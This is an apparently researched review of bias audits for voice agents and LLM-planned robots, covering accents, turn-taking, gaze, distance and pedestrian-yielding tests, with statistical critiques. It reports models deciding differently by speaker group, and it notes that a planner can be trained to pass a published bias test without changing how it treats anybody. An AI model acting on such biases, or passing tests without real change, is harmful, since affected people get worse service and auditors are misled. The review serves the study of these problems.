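Studies of speech models cover three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether the model understands the speaker, what it then decides or says, and how its own voice sounds. Users confuse them too. In an experiment in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), some participants heard a system ask a user with an accent to repeat a request in English. One called this "very rude" and another "extremely insulting", although the system had probably failed to recognise the words.

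Most of the evidence concerns understanding. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, had simulated customers telephone voice agents to return, exchange or cancel orders. An agent succeeded only if the shop's database ended up in the correct state and the agent had told the customer what she needed to know. In one comparison, the researchers replaced callers who had American accents with callers who had a variety of accents and left the 114 retail tasks unchanged:

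| Provider | American accents | Varied accents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 44% | −1 point |
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% | −11 points |
| xAI | 48% | 30% | −18 points |

With 114 independent tasks in each condition, the standard error of each change is about 6 points, though comparing results task by task could reduce it. The drop for xAI is hard to attribute to chance, but the drop for OpenAI is less certain. The simulated callers also differed in speaking style, and all their voices were synthetic, so Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative. In the failed calls they reviewed, the most common obstacle was verifying the caller's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even after callers spelled them out, and then could not help them any further.

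Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, controlled the voices more tightly. They used a speech synthesiser to produce the same 120 short texts in 24 voices that differed in gender, age and accent, and asked two models a comprehension question about each text. The share of correct answers fell in the same order for both:

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 (OpenAI) | gemini-3.1-flash-live (Google) |
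|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The fall of 5.7 points nearly doubles the error rate, from 6.2% to 11.9%. The gaps between age groups were 3.2 and 2.5 points. The permutation test moved whole voices between groups instead of single answers, which accounts for the clustering of answers by voice. However, one synthesiser produced all 24 voices, and it may render a Mandarin accent less clearly than a person with that accent speaks. Recordings of real people suggest that synthesis does not explain the whole accent gap. When Shamsaie and Modarressi tested a speech recogniser built on an older open model, it got 16.1% of words wrong for the accent it handled best and 28.7% for the one it handled worst.

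Differences between groups may arise from how a speech model represents recordings. It turns each recording into a long list of numbers, in which the pattern for what somebody says can overlap with the pattern for whose voice it is. Among ten open models, those with more overlap tended to have larger differences between groups (a correlation of 0.93). Training a small additional component to separate the two patterns narrowed the 12.6-point gap in word errors to 8.6 points and improved recognition for every accent.

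### What the agent decides or says

A model may understand every word and still decide differently because of the voice. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, tested this with about 7,200 synthetic recordings. Speakers described their background and asked, for instance, whether they were suitable for a job, an award or an assignment. The same text recurred in younger and older voices, in male and female voices, and in five accents. The score is the average difference between groups in the probability of a yes, ignoring its sign:

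| Model | Age | Gender | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.198 | 0.172 | 0.047 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.201 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.169 | 0.156 | 0.073 |

These scores are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference for each text before averaging. If a model gives one fixed answer to each recording, the age score is the share of texts for which the younger and older voices get different answers. A model that accepted ten of 100 applicants only in the younger voice and another ten only in the older one would score 0.20 without favouring either group. Two different young voices might also get different answers, so the age score should be compared with the score for such a pair, just as the spread across six groups should be compared with the spread across six identical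 runs.

In a second test by Wu and colleagues, the models favoured older men over younger speakers. The test used requests that the models had refused for every group, so stopping after the first answer would have shown no difference. The speaker then objected for up to four more turns. Qwen2.5-Omni reversed its decision for 88% of the older men, 71% of the younger men and 69% of the younger women. With GLM-4-Voice, the figures were 95%, 91% and 84%.

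The same experiment also tested recommendations of courses, careers and entertainment. For these, the article's text gives GPT-4o Audio the figures that its table gives Gemini, and vice versa, so the article doesn't establish which model was more consistent across groups.

Models may also fail to use the voice when they should. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) combined male and female voices with passages on stereotypically masculine, neutral or feminine topics in English, Spanish and Mandarin, and asked five models for the speaker's gender. OpenAI's gpt-audio was wrong 2% of the time when the topic matched the voice and 90% of the time when the topic contradicted it. It classified the male English voice as a woman's in every passage on a feminine topic. The topic shifted all five models' answers towards the stereotype, most strongly in the two commercial models.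 The study used only one male and one female voice per language, so it can't show how much this effect varies between speakers. But it suggests that a voice agent could describe a man who asks about nappies as a woman in its summary.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues compared the relevance and length of replies from three models. They put 40 questions to each model in six accents and two genders, 480 recordings in all, and measured relevance by how close a reply's wording was in meaning to the question. The largest gap in relevance was with one model, whose replies scored 0.77 for the Eastern European female voice and 0.65 for the male voice, though its replies to the female voice were 18 words shorter. The share of low-quality replies ranged from 15% to 33% between combinations of accent and gender, but these differences were not statistically significant. Each combination also used only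 one speaker's voice, so gaps between combinations may reflect differences between individual speakers rather than accent or gender.

The interactive part of the study gives reason for caution about asking users whether they noticed bias. Twenty-four people spoke to the system, sometimes hearing their own words converted into another voice, while 19 others listened to recorded conversations. The researchers had selected the replies beforehand and shuffled them, so the voice had no influence on which reply a participant heard. Even so, one participant, who may well have heard a gentle reply, attributed it to the voice, writing, "The AI was more gentle because I had a more feminine voice." Speaking through a converted voice also raised acceptability ratings for harmless replies, which averaged 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among people who only listened (p = .018).

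### How the agent's own voice sounds

No published study seems to report the pitch, loudness, speed or pauses of a speech model's replies separately for different groups of speakers. Most bias tests for speech models adapt written tests, such as the multiple-choice questions in *VoiceBBQ* (2025), and *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) notes that they therefore mainly test wording. Wu and colleagues scored only transcripts of the replies, and Ray and colleagues say they did not measure the agent's tone. So no one seems to have tested a machine the way Camp and colleagues tested police officers.

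Shamsaie and Modarressi compared how much spoken replies changed when the same question was asked in a different voice with how much they changed when the question itself was different. After they subtracted random variation, changing the voice had 0.23 times the effect of changing the question for the OpenAI model and 0.19 times for the Google model. But each comparison combined the words of the reply with its pitch, energy and rate, so the voice may have affected only the words.

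Liu and colleagues measured the sound of replies to test whether a feminine topic made the model's voice more feminine. On an index of pitch, resonance and the judgements of two gender classifiers, the average shift was −0.018, with a margin of 0.020, which is compatible with no shift. They warn against treating this result as reassuring, because three of the five models each speak in a single built-in voice whose apparent gender cannot change. The test would have found nothing in those three however biased they were. A model with a fixed voice can still speak faster, more quietly or with longer pauses, but the index was not designed to detect those changes.

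The tools for a proper test exist. *Sympatheia* (2026) extracts seven features from each spoken reply, covering the average and spread of pitch and energy, speaking rate, and the brightness of the sound. Its developers compared them by the emotion that the reply was meant to express. Investigators could compare the same features by speaker group, in four steps:

1. Record the same requests from many speakers in each group.

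2. Make the agent answer in fixed words, such as the pharmacy's opening hours, because a different sentence has its own melody and length.

3. Play each recording several times, to learn how much the reply varies when nothing has changed.

4. Average the replies to each speaker, then reshuffle group labels between whole speakers.

If speaking rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 words a minute, detecting a gap of 8 words a minute requires 98 independent replies per group. With ten replies to each speaker and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 186 replies, and therefore 19 speakers. One speaker per combination of accent and gender would be far too few.

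Such tests will matter more as developers teach models to adapt to the user's voice. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that most current models answer in much the same way whatever the user's tone, which they treat as a fault. Their benchmark scores both the wording and the speaking style of a reply, and rewards models for adapting to the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. In one example, a child who asks how to buy shares should be told that a parent may have to open the account. In another, a woman who wants gym clothes should be told about sports bras and leggings. The first reply addresses a legal need, while the second relies on a guess from the user's voice. A model trained on such rewards may also learn to speak more softly or slowly to some groups, and nobody would notice without measuring it.

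### Gaps, interruptions and pauses mistaken for endings

A voice agent also has to decide when to speak. Four measures describe most of what can go wrong:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Gap before reply | Start of the agent's reply − end of the person's turn (negative if they overlap) |
| Interruption rate | Share of the person's turns in which the agent starts speaking before the end |
| False-ending rate | Share of pauses within a turn that the agent treats as the end |
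| Response rate | Share of turns that get any reply |

People usually leave a gap of about 0.2 seconds between turns. The agents that Ray and colleagues tested were slower. Under realistic conditions, OpenAI's agent interrupted in 14% of turns, Google's in 21% and xAI's in 84%. These figures are averages across all the simulated callers. Investigators should report results for each group separately, and should include all four measures because an agent that never replies also never interrupts. They should also have people mark the ends of turns in an independent recording, because if the agent wrongly detects the end of a turn, its log will show that ending as real.

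False endings can create a disparity without any bias in how the agent responds to a voice. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, explain that systems rely on assumptions about pauses that suit typical adult conversation. A person who pauses in mid-sentence for cognitive reasons gets cut off as if she had finished. Suppose an agent replies after 0.7 seconds of silence, and that a typical request contains five pauses. If 2% of one group's pauses and 10% of another's last longer than that, the chances of at least one false ending are:

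1 − 0.98⁵ = 10%

1 − 0.90⁵ = 41%

Waiting 1.5 seconds instead would protect more of the second group, but everyone would wait 0.8 seconds longer for every reply. The agent could also learn each customer's usual pauses and so adapt to the person rather than the group.

Whether a silence is too long also depends on what the speaker wants. A question needs a prompt answer, while somebody who is thinking aloud may want none. In Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, at least three annotators judged the speaker's intention at each of 9,728 points in recorded conversations, with help from a language model. The researchers then compared the moment at which a system began to speak with when people begin in such cases. In simplified form, the timing score is:

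1 − ∫ w(t) [P(t) − S(t)]² dt / ∫ w(t) dt

P(t) is the probability that a person would have started replying by time t. S(t) is 0 until the system starts replying and 1 afterwards, and w(t) gives more weight to the moments that matter most. The score covers the period from 2 seconds before the end of the turn to 5 seconds after it. If every moment had the same weight, people always replied after 0.2 seconds, and a system replied after 1.6 seconds, P and S would differ for 1.4 of the 7 seconds, so the score would be 1 − 1.4 / 7 = 0.8.

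The overall score, which also includes scores for the length of replies and for overlapping speech, was 0.86 for humans and 0.47 for gpt-realtime-2, the best of eleven systems. The human score varied only from 0.84 to 0.87 across gender, age, first-language region, background noise and speed of speech. The best system scored 0.07 lower for Indian-English speakers than for North American ones. Its scores differed by 0.05 between age groups and by 0.02 between genders.

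If people can time their replies equally well for both groups, the lower score is not an unavoidable result of how Indian-English speakers talk. That inference is reasonable, but where there was enough data, the researchers fitted the standard for good timing to each group separately, which would itself tend to make the human scores alike. The article also gives no margin of error for the 0.07. The overall scores, based on all the episodes, have margins of about 0.02, but a group with 500 episodes would have a margin of roughly 0.09, or more if a few speakers supplied most of the episodes.

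The score also doesn't show what the system did wrong. A drop of 0.07 could come from late replies, interruptions or answers of the wrong length, so an audit should report the gap in seconds and the interruption rate as well. One cause may be that the systems adapt too little to the speaker. When Shamsaie and Modarressi swapped the description of a speaker's habits for that of somebody with opposite habits, the timing of every system barely changed, whereas people adjust their timing to the speaker considerably. A system that uses one rhythm for everybody meets the same-behaviour standard but suits some speakers better than others. Errors in recognising accented speech could also contribute.

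### Where a robot looks

When several people talk to a robot, its gaze signals whose turn it is. Three measures capture whether it favours somebody:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share of looking time | Seconds spent looking at this person / seconds spent looking at anyone in the group |
| First look | Share of encounters in which the robot looks at this person first |
| Response to being addressed | Share of this person's calls after which the robot turns to her, and the delay until it does |

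An external camera should record where the robot's head points, and where its eyes point if they move separately. Investigators also need a rule for what counts as looking at someone. If two customers stand half a metre apart and 2 m from the robot, they are only 14 degrees apart as seen from the robot, so with an error of more than 7 degrees, investigators can attribute a look to the wrong person.

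A robot's gaze can determine who takes part in a conversation. For *Conversational Gaze Mechanisms for Humanlike Robots* (2012), Mutlu, Kanda and colleagues ran 36 conversations between a robot and two people. The robot used gaze to treat both people as conversation partners, or one as a partner and the other as a bystander or non-participant. People behaved according to their assigned role 97% of the time. Their role also affected their rapport with the robot and how much they felt part of the group. The robot's gaze differed sharply between roles, so the results do not show what effect a slight preference for one person would have.

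In *Robot Gaze Can Mediate Participation Imbalance in Groups with Different Skill Levels* (2021), Gillet, Cumbal and colleagues had 72 people play a language game with a robot in pairs of one native speaker and one learner. In half of the conditions, the robot adapted its gaze to encourage whoever was contributing least. How much people spoke depended mainly on their own traits, but participation was more even with the adaptive gaze. A robot that looks less at people with a foreign accent could plausibly make participation less even.

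### Unequal gaze and unequal speaking time

A robot that follows one rule for everybody can still look at one person more, because people look at whoever is speaking and engineers often program robots to do the same. Suppose the pharmacy robot looks at the current speaker 90% of the time and at the other customer 10%, and divides its gaze equally while it talks itself. In a conversation of 100 seconds, customer A speaks for 40 seconds, customer B for 20 and the robot for 40:

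| Who is speaking | Looking at A | Looking at B |
|---|---|---|
| A, 40 s | 36 s | 4 s |
| B, 20 s | 2 s | 18 s |
| Robot, 40 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 58 s | 42 s |

A gets 58% of the robot's gaze and B gets 42%. If people in B's group tend to speak less, the audit will find a gap in gaze between the groups. Comparing the rows separately removes this gap, because each customer gets 90% of the robot's gaze while she speaks and half of it while the robot speaks. If B got only 70% while speaking, the robot would be treating her differently from A.

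But B may have spoken less because the robot looked at her less. Suppose that whoever the robot looks at when it stops talking takes the next turn 80% of the time. If it ends 60% of its turns looking at A, A takes this share of the next turns:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

If a robot's gaze leads someone to speak less, an analyst who adjusts for speaking time removes part of the gaze's harm from the estimate, just as adjusting for a customer's step back hides the effect of abrupt braking. Measuring the robot's first look avoids this problem if the look comes before anybody has spoken. The robot's gaze at the end of its first turn is nearly as good a measure.

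A scripted audit can hold speaking time constant. Two testers, one wearing a headscarf, enter together, stand on marked spots and say equally long sentences, drawing lots for who speaks first. On the next visit, the other tester wears the headscarf, and they draw lots for who stands on which side. The difference in looking time between the two visits then reflects the headscarf rather than one tester's more expressive face. If the robot looks first at the bare-headed tester on 70% of visits, about 47 independent visits give an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

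A second experiment can measure how the robot's gaze affects ordinary customers. The software randomly chooses which of two customers the robot looks at when it finishes a sentence, and a camera records who speaks next. Because the choice is random, any difference in who speaks next is an effect of the gaze. Investigators can then multiply that effect by the gap they found in the audit to estimate how many turns customers lose when they wear a headscarf.

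## What text-based tests of robot decisions show and miss

An audit of the pharmacy robot requires a working robot, a shop and a dozen testers. If a language model plans the robot's actions, investigators can instead ask the model in writing what it would do. This text-based evaluation scores the model's words, or its choices between written options, rather than the robot's physical behaviour.

### Asking a model how far away it would stand

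Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested two language models on decisions that robots make around people. In one task, the prompt explains that the robot can stand CLOSE, MODERATE or FAR, names a person, for instance "a German person", and breaks off just before the distance. The researchers then read out the probability that the model gives each of the three words as the continuation:

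P(option | prompt)

Azeem and colleagues put more than 70 descriptions into the same slot, covering gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and compared the probabilities. They followed SayCan, a planning method in which a language model rates a fixed list of actions. SayCan also takes into account how likely the robot is to succeed at each action, but they assumed the robot could do all of them equally well.

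A gap in probability is not yet a gap in distance. Suppose the pharmacy robot's controller translates the three words into 60, 100 and 180 cm:

| | CLOSE | MODERATE | FAR | Distance if the robot takes the most probable word | Average distance if it draws a word at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No headscarf | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 100 cm | 102 cm |
| Headscarf | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 100 cm | 110 cm |

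The same probabilities produce either no disparity or an 8 cm disparity, depending on how the robot uses them. When two words are almost tied, a shift of one percentage point can change the most probable word from MODERATE to FAR and add 80 cm.

The two models were GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, released by OpenAI in 2022) and Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. When asked which distance a person would prefer, GPT-3.5 chose FAR only for an autistic person, and Mistral chose it for atheists and Jewish people. Azeem and colleagues count FAR as harmful because keeping away from someone is a common way to slight them. An autistic customer might want the extra space, but the model had no information about her except that she was autistic.

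In a second task, the researchers asked the models which facial expression the robot would show. GPT-3.5 picked sadness for people described as Palestinian, blind, mute, paralysed or amputees, and happiness or surprise for everyone else. Mistral picked disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people, and fear for Arabs. When the researchers added neutrality, confusion and pity to the list, GPT-3.5 stopped choosing sadness for Palestinians and chose pity for blind and mute people. The results therefore depend partly on which options they offer.

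In a third set of tasks, the robot had to choose between two people, for example whom to help with luggage in a hotel lobby or whom to approach first in a museum. Azeem and colleagues ran each prompt with the two people in both orders and averaged the results. A positive number means that the model favoured the group named first:

| Comparison | GPT-3.5, hotel | GPT-3.5, museum | Mistral, hotel | Mistral, museum |
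|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men against women | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| White people against others | 0.07 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| Nondisabled against disabled people | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.28 | 0.24 |
| Adults against other ages | 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

GPT-3.5 had contradictory preferences that the 0.07 does not show. In the hotel, it preferred White guests to African American ones but Black guests to White ones. It also preferred Romani guests to White ones, but White guests to those the prompt called "Gypsy", a word many Romani people consider a slur. The model responded to particular words as well as to the groups they name.

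These hotel choices have a further weakness because the options are the descriptions themselves, and a model may give one phrase a higher probability whatever the question. The distance task avoids this problem because investigators compare the probability of the same word, FAR, across people. Mistral's results suggest that the problem did occur in the hotel tasks. The model preferred to help disabled people with luggage (by 0.28), but it also preferred to ask them to carry a heavy box (by 0.33). GPT-3.5 reversed its preference almost completely between the two tasks, so its answers did reflect the situation. Investigators could measure the preference for the phrase alone with a control prompt that asks the model to name either person at random, and then subtract it.

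Later models may behave quite differently from these two. In AgentFairBench, for instance, models from 2026 showed few consistent gaps between names. The results from the two earlier models are best taken as evidence that a language model can give a robot discriminatory instructions.

### Whether a driverless car would stop

In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a single decision, using more realistic material. For their benchmark, FairYield, they selected street images of pedestrians about to cross and had a model describe each one in up to five sentences. After removing any mention of gender and any hint that the driver had to stop, they had 3,157 scenes. They then added a description of the pedestrian, changed nothing else, and asked four language models whether the car should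 stop.

| Model | Pedestrian | Share of scenes in which the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (8B) | Woman | 61% |
| Qwen-3 (8B) | No gender indicated | 92% |
| Qwen-3 (8B) | Paralysed | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Paralysed | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Any other disability label | 99.6% to 100% |
| Mistral (7B) | Woman | 98% |
| Mistral (7B) | Man | 97% |

Qwen-3 also stopped significantly less often for women than for men. GPT-4o, the largest of the four, stopped for nearly everyone, and its significant differences were as small as half a percentage point. It stopped slightly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones.

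The 10% figure may reflect how the model handles implausible text more than how it treats disabled people. The description of a paralysed pedestrian about to step off the kerb is contradictory, and the model may have inferred that nobody was going to cross. A car given that description would still drive on, but "wheelchair user" makes a better test.

Yoldas and colleagues compared the stopping rates for pairs of descriptions with chi-square tests, which treat the two rates as coming from separate sets of scenes. In fact, every description appeared in the same 3,157 scenes. McNemar's test suits such data, because it uses only the scenes in which the answer changed. If the car stops for the woman but not for the man in b scenes, and for the man but not for the woman in c scenes, the statistic is:

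(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < .05. At the rates in the table, Mistral drove on in about 63 scenes with a woman and 95 with a man, so b − c is 32. If the 63 scenes are all among the 95, only 32 answers changed and the statistic is 32. If the two sets have no scene in common, 158 answers changed and the statistic is 6.5, the same as the ordinary chi-square. Ignoring the pairing therefore didn't create a false difference here, but it may have hidden some real ones.

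The number of tests is a bigger problem. Within the seven categories of identity, the descriptions and the original scene form 214 pairs per model, or 856 across the four models. If no description made a systematic difference, about 43 of those pairs would still have a p value below .05 by chance. Yoldas and colleagues mention no correction for this. Qwen-3's gap of 31 points would remain significant after any correction, but GPT-4o's gap of half a point, which amounts to 16 scenes, might not.

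The large number of scenes also makes the test look broader than it is. Like repeated visits by one tester, 3,157 scenes with the same added phrase measure only the effect of that phrase. Other phrases, such as "a lady" or "a woman with shopping bags", might have different effects, as "Romani" and "Gypsy" did. Investigators who want to generalise to women need several phrasings, and should treat the scenes that share a phrasing as a cluster.

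### When the model guesses who is in the picture

For models that take images, Yoldas and colleagues could not hold the scene constant, because no two photographs differ only in the pedestrian. They relied instead on the model's own judgements, first asking whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car needed to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. If both answers were yes, they asked separately whether the car should stop and which group the pedestrian seemed to belong to.

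Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of pedestrians it classed as "fair white", 6% of those it classed as "brown" and none of those with the darkest skin. This resembles the bias of human drivers at crosswalks, but another model, SPHINX, stopped for 20% of the people it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as White. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of women and 28% of men, the reverse of the gender gap in Qwen-3's text results. The test could not include GPT-4o because it refused to guess anyone's identity.

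These results are associations, and the pictures differ in much besides the pedestrian. If a model tends to classify pedestrians in badly lit photographs as dark-skinned, and also tends to choose driving on in those photographs, the gap will appear even though skin tone plays no part in the decision. All the rates are also surprisingly low, given that the models' previous answers were that the car needed to stop. When a model's answers conflict in most scenes, the remaining scenes are a poor basis for comparison. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that this test is less robust than the one with added text.

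### Two offices at the end of a corridor

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, had models choose a robot's route. In a simulated building, the robot had to deliver a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two human-resources officers, whose offices were equally far away. The model received floor plans with the two routes drawn in and profiles of the officers, Tom (25, Asian) and Mary (55, American). In 100 runs each, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently sent the robot to Mary, so she would get all the work.

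Age, gender, name and origin changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Liu and colleagues suggest one explanation is that a 55-year-old may seem more experienced. The prompt also ends with a sample answer that gives 0.0 to the first officer and 1.0 to the second. Mary was the second, so the models may partly have copied the sample.

A follow-up experiment suggests that copying doesn't fully explain the result. Liu and colleagues randomly exchanged parts of the profiles before the model received them, and the more they exchanged, the more evenly the robot divided its deliveries between the officers. A model that only copied the sample would have kept choosing the second office. Putting Mary first in half of the runs would have answered the question more simply. The 100 runs don't help answer it because they repeat the same pair of people.

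### What happens between the word and the floor

In this office study, the model picks one of two routes computed by ordinary path-planning software, and the robot follows it. The test therefore covers where the robot goes but not how it behaves on arrival. Most text-based tests leave similar parts of a robot's behaviour untested, and the pharmacy robot's 8 cm could arise in any of those parts.

A prompt might describe a customer as "a Muslim woman", but the robot's camera records a dark outline around a face. If the robot's vision software describes her only as "a customer", the planner can't respond to her headscarf. If it describes her as "a person in a hood", the planner may treat her as suspicious, a reaction no researcher thought to test. Descriptions can also include details nobody requested. The model that described the street scenes for FairYield mentioned the pedestrian's gender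 258 times.

Some models take images or sound directly instead of a written description. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) edited 48 photographs of people at work so that only the apparent race and gender of the face changed. The models' judgements of income and education still differed between groups. *VoiceBBQ*, a multiple-choice test, played the same passages to two models in 16 synthetic voices, so a transcript would have been identical for every voice. LLaMA-Omni's answers to questions about gender identity and social class changed significantly with the speaker's gender, while Qwen2-Audio's did not.

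Worded options hide the size of a difference, as cut-offs do. If the pharmacy robot's planner calls everything from 80 to 120 cm MODERATE, then 100 and 108 cm get the same word. But a forced choice can make a small preference look much larger than it is. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose which of two people in Chen and colleagues' photographs earned more, it picked the same group almost every time in 79% of the pairings between groups. When it instead placed one person at a time in a salary band, the gap between men and women was comparatively small. With GPT-5, the format changed the direction of the gender gap in education. The model tended to pick the man as the better educated of two people, but gave women the higher level of education when it judged each photograph separately.

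The detector and the controller, which sit below the planner, can add their own disparities. If the detector underestimates the distance to people in headscarves, the robot will stop farther from them than from others even though the planner chooses MODERATE for everyone, and no question put to the planner will reveal the difference.

Text-based tests don't measure how quickly a robot acts. If a robot decides to approach two customers, the test records "approach" for both, even if the robot would take two seconds longer to recognise one of them, or would drive towards her more slowly because its estimate of her position is less certain.

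Most such tests also start each prompt with no record of earlier encounters, while a robot in a shop may keep notes on its customers. Suppose a customer steps back because the robot brakes abruptly, and the robot wrongly records that she prefers more distance. That note becomes part of the prompt on her next visit, and the planner may choose FAR. Testing the planner with an empty memory would miss both her reaction and its consequences over a year of visits. Investigators can partly fix this by running the test with notes from real encounters.

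Text-based tests can also find bias that has little or no effect on people because the robot can't fully carry it out. A planner may choose disgust for some customers when the robot's face can only smile, or choose FAR when the robot's safety software keeps every stopping distance between 90 and 110 cm.

### Whether answers predict actions

A model that denies a stereotype when asked about it may still act on one. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) compared the two by having six language models invent characters and make decisions as them. For each identity and situation, a model wrote 100 short biographies, for instance of women who might face a flood. It then played each character and chose whether to evacuate or stay. The researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest rates of a choice across groups. They compared this gap with those in simulations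 where every group had the same rate, which avoids the mistake in the draft of AgentFairBench.

They also told the model that somebody had evacuated and asked directly which gender that person most likely had, with "unknown" as one of the answers. Newer models showed less bias than older ones on these direct questions but more in the role play, where nearly all the simulations produced significant differences. The differences mostly ran in the same direction as those in studies of real people but were much larger.

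This is good evidence that polite answers don't guarantee even-handed choices. It is weaker evidence of how far a model's actions differ from its answers, because the two tests differ in other ways too. The direct question allows the answer "unknown", but the role play forces a choice. The instructions for writing a biography also ask how likely the character would be to evacuate, so a model can write the stereotype into the biography and then follow it. The "action" is still a choice between two options described in text. The test also varies the identity of the character that the agent plays, whereas a pharmacy robot would serve customers whose identities vary.

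Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, used the same technique to look for such differences in everyday situations. GPT-5.4 wrote the situations, based on an American survey of how people spend their time, and then played 20 characters per group in each. The atlas contains 506 cases, and in nearly half of them all the characters in at least one group made the same choice. In one case, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. In another, 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with all those in the other political groups.

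The researchers were looking for bias, so the 506 cases they found don't measure how common it is. They tested 804 combinations of an activity and a kind of identity. When the first situation they wrote for a combination showed no significant difference, they wrote up to three more, and they did not adjust the p values. With four attempts at the 5% level, chance alone would produce a case in about 19% of combinations, or roughly 150, so most of the 506 must reflect real differences. When the researchers repeated 306 cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups ranked in largely the same order in 93% and 94% of them. But the new models played characters that GPT-5.4 had written, so the repetition tested how they act on a biography, not whether they would write the same one.

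Tests of longer sequences of actions give less clear results. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, told agents to take on an identity before they carried out tasks such as finding and moving objects in a simulated household. GPT-4o-mini completed 52% of the household tasks without an assigned identity, about 46% as a man and about 58% as a non-binary person. All the published success rates for these tasks are multiples of 2%, which suggests that there were only 50 tasks. If so, each shift amounts to three tasks, well within what chance could produce. Some shifts in a card game were much larger, up to 26 percentage points, but they followed no consistent pattern across models.

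The most direct test of whether one kind of answer predicts another comes from speech models. For *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) trained three models to prefer stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral answers on one multiple-choice test of gender bias, and then gave them another. Before training, Qwen2-Audio chose the anti-stereotypical answer for 43% of the female voices in the Spoken StereoSet test. Training it to choose that answer on the same test raised the share to 99%, but training it to do so on a different test left the share at 41%. For male voices, training on the different test raised the share slightly, from 50% to 59%.

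The models then had to give longer answers to speakers who described a problem at work, wanted career advice or applied for promotion. Training changed these answers only modestly, and not always in the intended direction. One model that had learned to give neutral answers mostly replied "none of the above" on the second test, so it had learned to decline the options rather than to treat people equally.

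A bias that a model acquired from millions of documents may carry over more widely than the preferences in this experiment, which the researchers installed by training on a narrow set of questions. But their result suggests that a manufacturer could train a robot's planner until it passes a published bias test without changing how the robot treats anybody. *When Voice Matters* (2025), by Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely, reports that the order of the options can also affect a speech model's score, as it does with text.

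No study here compares a robot's written choices with its measured movements. Evidence from related tasks suggests that a robot is worth auditing if its planner gives clearly different answers for different groups, and that an audit is still necessary if the answers are the same.

### What text tests do well

Despite these gaps, an investigator with a new robot should probably begin with text-based tests. FairYield contains written descriptions of about 584,000 scenes, including combinations of gender with ethnicity, age or disability. Staging that many crossings at one a minute would take more than a year without a break, and it would be dangerous because some of the cars would not stop. Live audits can seldom cover more than a few group cues, so text may be the only practical way to search for the rare combination of identities that a robot treats worst.

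Text also allows an exact comparison, because two prompts can differ in a single word, whereas testers' visits always differ in other ways too. If researchers can read the model's probabilities, they don't need to repeat the prompt to average out random choices. They can also detect a shift that doesn't change the most probable answer, such as a rise in the probability of FAR from 0.10 to 0.20.

Finally, a text test examines the planner separately from the rest of the robot. If the pharmacy robot keeps its distance from customers in headscarves but its planner gives the same answers for everyone, engineers can look first at the detector and the controller. They can also repeat the test overnight after every software update, long before testers could return to the shops.

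### Robots that turn images into movement

Text tests suit robots whose planner chooses between words, such as MODERATE and FAR. They are less suited to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements without having to choose between such words. Researchers can still question the language model inside such a system, but its answers don't control the robot's movements.

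*RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these models, π0, on a simulated grasping task. It varied the colour of the object and the position, angle and distance of the camera, and measured how much the success rate changed. The test involved no people, so it measured sensitivity to appearance, not discrimination. An investigator could adapt the method by having the robot hand a bag to simulated customers who differ only in skin tone or clothing, and recording the distance, speed and delay of each handover.

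Anyone who borrows the method should first subtract chance. Liu and colleagues' main measure is the standard deviation of the success rate across, say, colours, divided by the average rate. They ran each task five times. If a robot succeeds with the same probability p whatever the colour, five runs per task will still produce a coefficient of about:

√[(1 − p) / (5p)]

| What varied | π0's average success | Published coefficient | Coefficient expected by chance |
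|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 54% | 38% | 41% |
| Camera angle | 58% | 37% | 38% |
| Camera distance | 44% | 53% | 50% |
| Camera position | 30% | 85% | 68% |
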